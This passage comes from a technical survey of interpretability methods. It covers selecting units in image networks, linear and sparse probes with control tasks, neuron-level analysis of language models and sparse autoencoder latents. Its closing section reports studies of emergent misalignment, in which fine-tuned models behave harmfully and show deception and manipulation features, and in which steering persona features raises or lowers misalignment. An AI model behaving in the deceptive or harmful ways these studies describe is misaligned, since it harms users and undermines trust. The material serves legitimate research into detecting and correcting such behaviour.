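Neuhaus and colleagues were looking only for *harmful* features, which can trigger the class without the object, so the lower count in the last row does not mean that directions are worse. On the robust network that Singla and colleagues had used, their top five directions for "hummingbird" included the feeder, while the top five units did not include it and showed groups of pictures similar to one another. The lasso's tendency to skip near-duplicates, a drawback in ablation tests, could likewise be an advantage when a person has time to look at only five units.

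Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed their findings with real photographs that show the spurious feature but not the object. Four networks classified feeders without birds as hummingbirds, and graffiti as freight cars. For each of 100 features, the researchers collected 75 such photographs and measured how well a network's class probability separated them from pictures of the class. The robust network had an average AUC of 0.63. This slightly exaggerates its weakness, because a photograph qualified only if at least two of the four networks assigned it to the class, and the robust network was one of the four. But VOLO-D5, which was not used in the selection, still reached only 0.88.

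The human judgements were a small part of the work, but they also led directly to a repair. Neuhaus and colleagues removed each spurious direction's positive contribution to the class score and kept any negative contribution. The robust network's AUC rose from 0.63 to 0.76, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 56.8%.

### Automatic labels

A program can also identify what a filter detects. The original version of *Network Dissection* compared each filter with 1,197 annotated concepts and counted it as a detector for its best match if their intersection over union (IoU) was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, because a filter and a concept that cover equally large areas need to share only about 8% of each.

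A second group of raters checked the human descriptions that the first group had accepted. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 91% of these descriptions, while raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels. In the first layer, the rates were 82% for the human descriptions and 37% for the automatic labels. The automatic labels did worse there mainly because the annotations contain few of the simple colours and textures that early filters respond to.

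The same study gives a reason for reading single units. It replaced the 256 units of a layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures preserve all the information, so a network could be just as accurate with them, but the number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80%. Random mixtures are much harder to read than single units, although Neuhaus and colleagues show that carefully chosen mixtures can be very readable.

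A model trained on both pictures and text can instead describe the pictures that excite a filter, without needing a fixed list of concepts. The problem of "pet" and "animal" that Oikarinen and colleagues describe remains, and a fluent description may make a guess look better founded than it is. The description could be checked with the test that Borowski and colleagues gave to people. A reader who has not seen the pictures would use the description to predict the filter's response to new ones, including near misses such as bears.

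As automatic descriptions improve, saving a reader's time becomes a weaker reason for selection, because a program that can describe five filters can describe all 512. But the full list will include entries such as "water", "hull" and "dog's ear", and a reader who wants to know how the network recognises boats still needs selection to find the relevant ones.

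## Comparison with probing, on single units and on learned features

A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's hidden responses to find out whether they reveal some property of the input. By this definition, the regression of Oramas and colleagues is a probe. Researchers who work on probes, mostly with language models, have met many of the problems that affect unit selection and tested more of the remedies.

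### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on each layer of a network, with the network's own classes as the target. If h is the list of responses in a layer, the probe calculates

softmax(Wh + b),

where W and b are the probe's own weights and constants, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The network's weights stay as they are. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places at once.

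The table shows how often their probes misclassified new ImageNet pictures at different depths of ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks of layers.

| Position of the probe | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Pixels | 99% |
| After block 4 | 87% |
| After block 8 | 77% |
| After block 12 | 57% |
| After block 16 | 31% |

The error falls after every block but one, although training optimizes only the final output. This fits the earlier point that later layers add no information but make the existing information easier to use. A regression on all layers should therefore select mostly late units, as Escorcia and colleagues found for attributes.

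A probe can be accurate without reflecting anything the network has learned. In a small network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training. This supports the earlier suggestion to run any selection on an untrained network too.

### The regression as a sparse probe

The regression differs from an ordinary linear probe mainly in its purpose.

| | Typical linear probe | Regression for selecting units |
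| --- | --- | --- |
| Result of interest | Accuracy on new inputs | Units with nonzero weights |
| Target | Often an outside property, such as "furry" | The network's own classes |
| Candidate pool | One layer | All layers together |
| Weights | Nearly all nonzero | Mostly zero |

A probe that predicts an outside property, such as fur, with high accuracy reveals information that the network was not trained to represent. When the target is one of the network's own classes, the information is already known to be there, and only its location is in doubt.

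It is harder to determine which units carry the information about a class. If two units respond alike, choosing one over the other changes the list of selected units but not the probe's accuracy.

The pool also affects what it means when a unit is not selected. If filters in two layers respond to hulls, separate probes would detect hulls in both layers, but a joint regression may select only one of the filters. A layer with no selected units can therefore still contain plenty of information about boats.

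### Control tasks

A probe may be accurate because the network represents the property, or because the probe has learned to work out the answer from other information. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to estimate how much the probe contributes. Their probes predicted parts of speech from the responses of ELMo, a language model. For the control task, they gave every word a fixed random tag. For example, "pizza" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

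Hewitt and Liang subtract a probe's accuracy on random tags from its accuracy on real tags. They call the difference the probe's selectivity, which is unrelated to the class selectivity of a unit. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

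Replacing the linear probe with the largest one raises accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and 21.6 points on random tags, so the largest probe's accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This supports using a linear model for unit selection. But even the linear probe memorised a lot, and so can a sparse probe that keeps thousands of weights, as in the first experiment of Escorcia and colleagues.

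The control can also change which layer looks best. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had the larger difference in accuracy between real and random tags (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to recognise the word itself, which helps a probe guess its tag.

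*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word such as "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same tag in the control task. The best strategy for the control is therefore memorisation, which is not much like the real task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other evidence indicates the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that only the probe, not the network's representations, can help with a random task.

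A control can instead target one specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels, by an average of 0.284 AUC for one model and 0.263 for another. Similarly, shuffling boat labels separately among pictures with and without water would test whether a boat probe is only detecting water.

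The original kind of control needs inputs that fall into groups, such as the occurrences of a word. The flower pictures of Oramas and colleagues would be suitable, since they include 25 crops and rotations of each view. One could assign each view a random class, shared by all 25 versions, and measure how well the regression predicts these classes by recognising views.

### Single neurons in language models

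Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, used a sparse probe to select neurons in translation and language models. They recorded the neurons' responses to the words in 20,000 sentences and fitted a logistic regression to predict properties such as part of speech from those responses. They used the elastic net so that the probe could keep groups of correlated neurons, and ranked the neurons by absolute weight.

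They then kept only the neurons at the top or bottom of the ranking. In one test, they set all other neurons to zero and left the classifier unchanged. In another, they trained a new classifier on the remaining neurons. The table shows the accuracy for English parts of speech in a translation model, where using all the neurons gave 93.5%.

| Neurons kept | Old classifier | New classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
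| Top 10% | 69.8% | 89.1% |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8% | 80.6% |
| Top 20% | 84.1% | 91.2% |
| Bottom 20% | 21.5% | 87.2% |

The huge gap between top-ranked and bottom-ranked neurons with the old classifier is almost inevitable, because that classifier gave the bottom-ranked neurons the smallest weights. The new classifier is a fairer test, and it shows that the ranking is useful but that much of the information is also available from the bottom-ranked neurons.

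A simple baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag, without using the network, is right 91.6% of the time. The top 20% of neurons do slightly worse, so they may do little more than identify the word.

Properties also differ in how many neurons they involve. Dalvi and colleagues counted the top neurons that together held 25% of the weight for each property. Names of months needed only a couple, the end of a sentence fewer than ten, and nouns and verbs several dozen. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) also found verbs spread over many neurons and interjections concentrated in a few. Classes in an image network may differ in the same way, and a single budget for all of them, such as μ = 10, would then be too small for some.

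Dalvi and colleagues also removed neurons from the translation model itself. Removing the neurons most relevant to parts of speech did less damage than removing the top neurons in a ranking made without labels. That ranking favours neurons that correlate strongly with a neuron in a separately trained model. Removing its top 50 neurons, or 2.5% of the total, lowered BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while removing its bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Neurons that reveal a word's part of speech are thus not necessarily the ones that matter most for translation.

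### A limit on the number of neurons

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, directly limited each probe to at most k neurons from a layer. They looked for more than 100 properties in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

This limit is easier to interpret than μ because it does not depend on the scale of the responses. But finding the best set of neurons is hard, since a layer of 4,096 neurons has almost 10 quadrillion sets of five. Gurnee and colleagues used an exact search for small k. For larger k, they repeatedly refitted the probe and dropped the neurons with the smallest weights. Other researchers score each neuron separately and take the top k.

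These methods can disagree even when there are only three filters. In the earlier example, an irrelevant water filter correlates with the hull and sail filters. On its own, the water filter explains 72% of the variation in the target, while the hull and sail filters each explain 50%.

| Method | Selected when k = 1 | Selected when k = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact search | Water | Hull and sail |
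| Separate scores | Water | Water, and hull or sail |
| Dropping the smallest weight | Hull or sail | Hull and sail |

The lasso mistakenly selects the water filter. An exact search avoids this mistake with k = 2 but not with k = 1, so it is worth looking at the selection for several values of k.

Many of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found with k = 1 respond to the context of a word, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. They tested such neurons by setting one at a time to zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing one French neuron increased the model's prediction loss on French text by an average of 8%. In the largest, which has about 524,000, the increase was only 0.2%. They also measured the loss on other kinds of text, which hardly changed. The ablation study by Meynen and colleagues did not include this check on other classes.

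A neuron can look more specific in the probing data than it is. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, which means it missed few titles and raised few false alarms. But paper titles caused less than half of its activations, and section titles caused the rest. The F1 score didn't reflect this because section titles are rare among the randomly chosen words in the probing data.

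The same could easily happen with pictures. Suppose a filter responds to all 1,000 pictures of boats and to 1% of the 999,000 other pictures. It separates the classes very well, yet only about 9% of the pictures that activate it show boats. Counting how many pictures of each class activate a selected filter across the whole collection would reveal this.

### The quality of the ranking and the quality of the probe

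If a probe does well on the top-ranked neurons, the credit may belong to the ranking or to the probe. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, separated the two. They worked with multilingual BERT, whose layers have 768 neurons each, and compared three rankings:

- The linear ranking uses the weights of a linear probe, much as Dalvi and colleagues do.
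- The Gaussian ranking adds one neuron at a time to a probe that assumes bell-shaped distributions.
- The probeless ranking uses only the difference between a neuron's mean responses, for example to past-tense and present-tense words.

They tested each ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe on 156 combinations of language, grammatical property and layer. In almost half of the cases, every ranking did better than a random order and every reversed ranking did worse, as expected. In the others, one probe with a random or reversed ranking could beat the other probe with its own ranking. The Gaussian probe was usually more accurate, but it did worse than the linear probe on Hewitt and Liang's measure, which suggests that it memorised more.

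Antverg and Belinkov then changed the neurons' responses to find out which neurons the model uses. Setting the responses to zero had little effect. In one early layer, doing this to about 400 of the 768 neurons usually left the output unchanged. Shifting the responses worked much better. To turn the present tense into the past, they moved each selected neuron's response towards its mean for past-tense words, with larger steps for higher-ranked neurons. The intervention succeeded if it changed only the intended property, so "makes" should become "made" but not "make" or "prepared".

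The table averages their results for English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender in three layers, at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping.

| Ranking | Successful changes | Neurons changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 32% | 79 |
| Gaussian | 25% | 96 |
| Probeless | 36% | 44 |

The Gaussian ranking was best at choosing small sets for prediction but worst here. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a layer contains and the information the model uses overlap but are not the same.

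They also conclude that the probeless ranking is best at finding the neurons the model uses. This is less certain, because the test favours that ranking. The size of each shift depends on the difference between two means, and the probeless ranking selects the neurons with the largest difference. A suppressor such as the glare filter has the same mean for both groups, so the intervention would not shift it, even if the model relied on it. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as the probeless one.

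Still, the results suggest that a simple comparison of means, like class selectivity, is a serious competitor to regression.

### Why one neuron may respond to several patterns

All these methods assume that single neurons are sensible units to select, but many neurons respond to several unrelated patterns. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that detected compound words such as "prime factors" almost perfectly in the probing data. But in a larger collection of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

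One explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more patterns than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each. Suppose a layer has four neurons and every pattern activates two of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six patterns, and each neuron responds to three of them.

If only one pattern is present, the active pair identifies it. But the patterns for pairs 1–2 and 3–4 together activate all four neurons, and so do the patterns for pairs 1–3 and 2–4, so these two combinations can't be told apart. Superposition therefore works best for patterns that rarely occur together. Two-word phrases are ideal because only one of them can end at any word. In one model, Gurnee and colleagues summed the responses of three neurons that each reacted to many phrases, and the sum separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other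 word combination they observed.

Suppose neurons 1 and 2 together represent hulls. A regression can select both neurons and predict hulls well, but a person who looks at the pictures that activate neuron 1 will see three unrelated things. If one of these activates the neuron much more strongly than the others, the person may see only that one and misunderstand why the regression selected the neuron.

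Sparse autoencoders, whose latents Enkhbayar tested with knockoffs, are meant to undo the mixing. The encoder calculates the latents, which usually outnumber the layer's neurons. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by a fixed direction in the layer (a pattern of neuron responses) and adds up the results. Either a lasso penalty or a rule that keeps only the largest values limits how many latents are active. In the example, an ideal autoencoder would have six latents, one for each pair of neurons, and the regression could select the one for hulls.

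### Probes on learned features

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better when trained on latents than on the model's original responses. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks and mainly the language model Gemma 2 9B, with autoencoders of about 16,000 to 1 million latents. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose mean responses differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and fitted a logistic regression with a lasso penalty to them. They compared these probes with five kinds of classifier trained on the original responses.

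Kantamneni and colleagues chose the best method for each task on validation data and then measured its AUC on test data. This avoids making latents look better than they are by trying many autoencoders and reporting the best test result. They ran the comparison once with latent probes among the candidates and once without. They selected a latent probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, but including latent probes slightly lowered the average test AUC. Latent probes also did not help when training examples were scarce or one group was much larger than the other, and they did no better than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

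Latent probes often did worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase.

The case for latents is stronger when the goal is to understand a probe. In a task of distinguishing human from AI-generated text, one latent reached an AUC of 0.82, although it responded mainly to punctuation. This revealed a flaw in the data, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that the baseline, an ordinary logistic regression, could reveal the same flaw. When they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too responded most strongly to punctuation.

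One result favours a single latent. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels. On the sentences where they differed, a latent that responds to ungrammatical text matched the majority vote far more often than the logistic regression did. A probe with only one latent has little capacity to fit the errors in its training labels. But the two were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences.

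Automatic descriptions of latents can also be misleading. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who relied on the description might have wrongly dismissed the latent as spurious.

These experiments measure prediction, which Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy for usefulness. Someone who wants a short, readable list of features might accept slightly lower accuracy. Still, the results are a strong reason not to assume that a regression on latents finds anything a regression on neurons would miss.

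### Features that change between runs or miss cases

Unlike a trained network's neurons, which are fixed, its latents depend on the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other and counted it as shared if the two had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder, where 1 means identical directions.

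In Pythia 160M, a small language model, two autoencoders with about 32,000 latents each shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents each shared only 30%. Training more autoencoders finds counterparts for more latents, but slowly. After nine runs on Pythia 160M, about 35% of an autoencoder's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the latents without a counterpart were easy to interpret, so any one autoencoder probably misses several meaningful features. A regression can't select a feature that is missing from its pool. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between autoencoders with a lasso penalty than between those that keep only the largest values.

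If the 42% rate also applied to selected latents, only about four in ten would have a counterpart in a second autoencoder. The true rate could be higher, because latents that predict a label well may be easier to find again. One could repeat the selection with several autoencoders and keep the latents that match, much as stability selection repeats the lasso on different samples.

A latent may also fail to respond in cases that it appears to cover. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studies this with latents for the first letter of a word. Suppose one latent represents "starts with L" and another represents the word "lion". Both should be active for "lion". But the autoencoder can activate one fewer latent if the "lion" latent also supplies the information about the first letter. The general latent is then inactive for "lion" but still responds to most other words that start with L. The paper calls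 this absorption and finds more of it in autoencoders that have more latents or allow fewer to be active.

In an image network, a latent for boats could fail to activate on gondolas because a separate gondola latent activates instead. The images that activate the boat latent most strongly would all show boats, so they would not reveal this exception. The regression could compensate by also selecting the gondola latent, but a strict limit on the number of selected latents might exclude it, since gondolas are a small share of all boats.

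The same paper uses sparse probes to detect a related problem, the splitting of one feature into several latents, by increasing k one step at a time and checking for a jump in accuracy. For the letter L, the F1 score rose sharply from k = 1 to k = 2, which suggests that the feature is split across two latents. For N, it stayed about the same. This check is just as easy to run on filters, but a jump can also mean that the class combines several different features.

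### Testing a selected feature by changing it

Researchers have used latents to study emergent misalignment, in which a language model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can start to behave harmfully in unrelated areas. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes this to features that represent "misaligned personas", in particular a "toxic persona". Steering a model towards these features increases the misalignment, and steering it away reduces it. The toxic persona feature also helps distinguish misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before their sampled answers show any misalignment.

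Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied emergent misalignment in four open-weight models. They compared each model's features before and after harmful fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning served as the label. The features that grew stronger were related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models to nearly normal rates.

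This is better evidence of causal relevance than a probe could provide, because changing the selected feature changes the behaviour in both directions. But 62% is the highest rate, so it does not show what a typical selected feature does. Steering can also push a response far beyond its normal range, and the result may then not reflect how the model ordinarily uses the feature.

The same design would work for an image classifier. After selecting a latent for "boat", one could amplify it in pictures of empty beaches and suppress it in pictures of boats, then check how often the answer changes to or from "boat".

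Steering needs a baseline as much as ablation does. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) argues that superposition makes it essential to include a control with as many random directions as selected ones. When features overlap, steering in almost any direction changes several of them slightly. But random directions may be as weak a baseline as random filters. A stricter control would steer with latents that respond just as strongly to boats but that the regression did not select.
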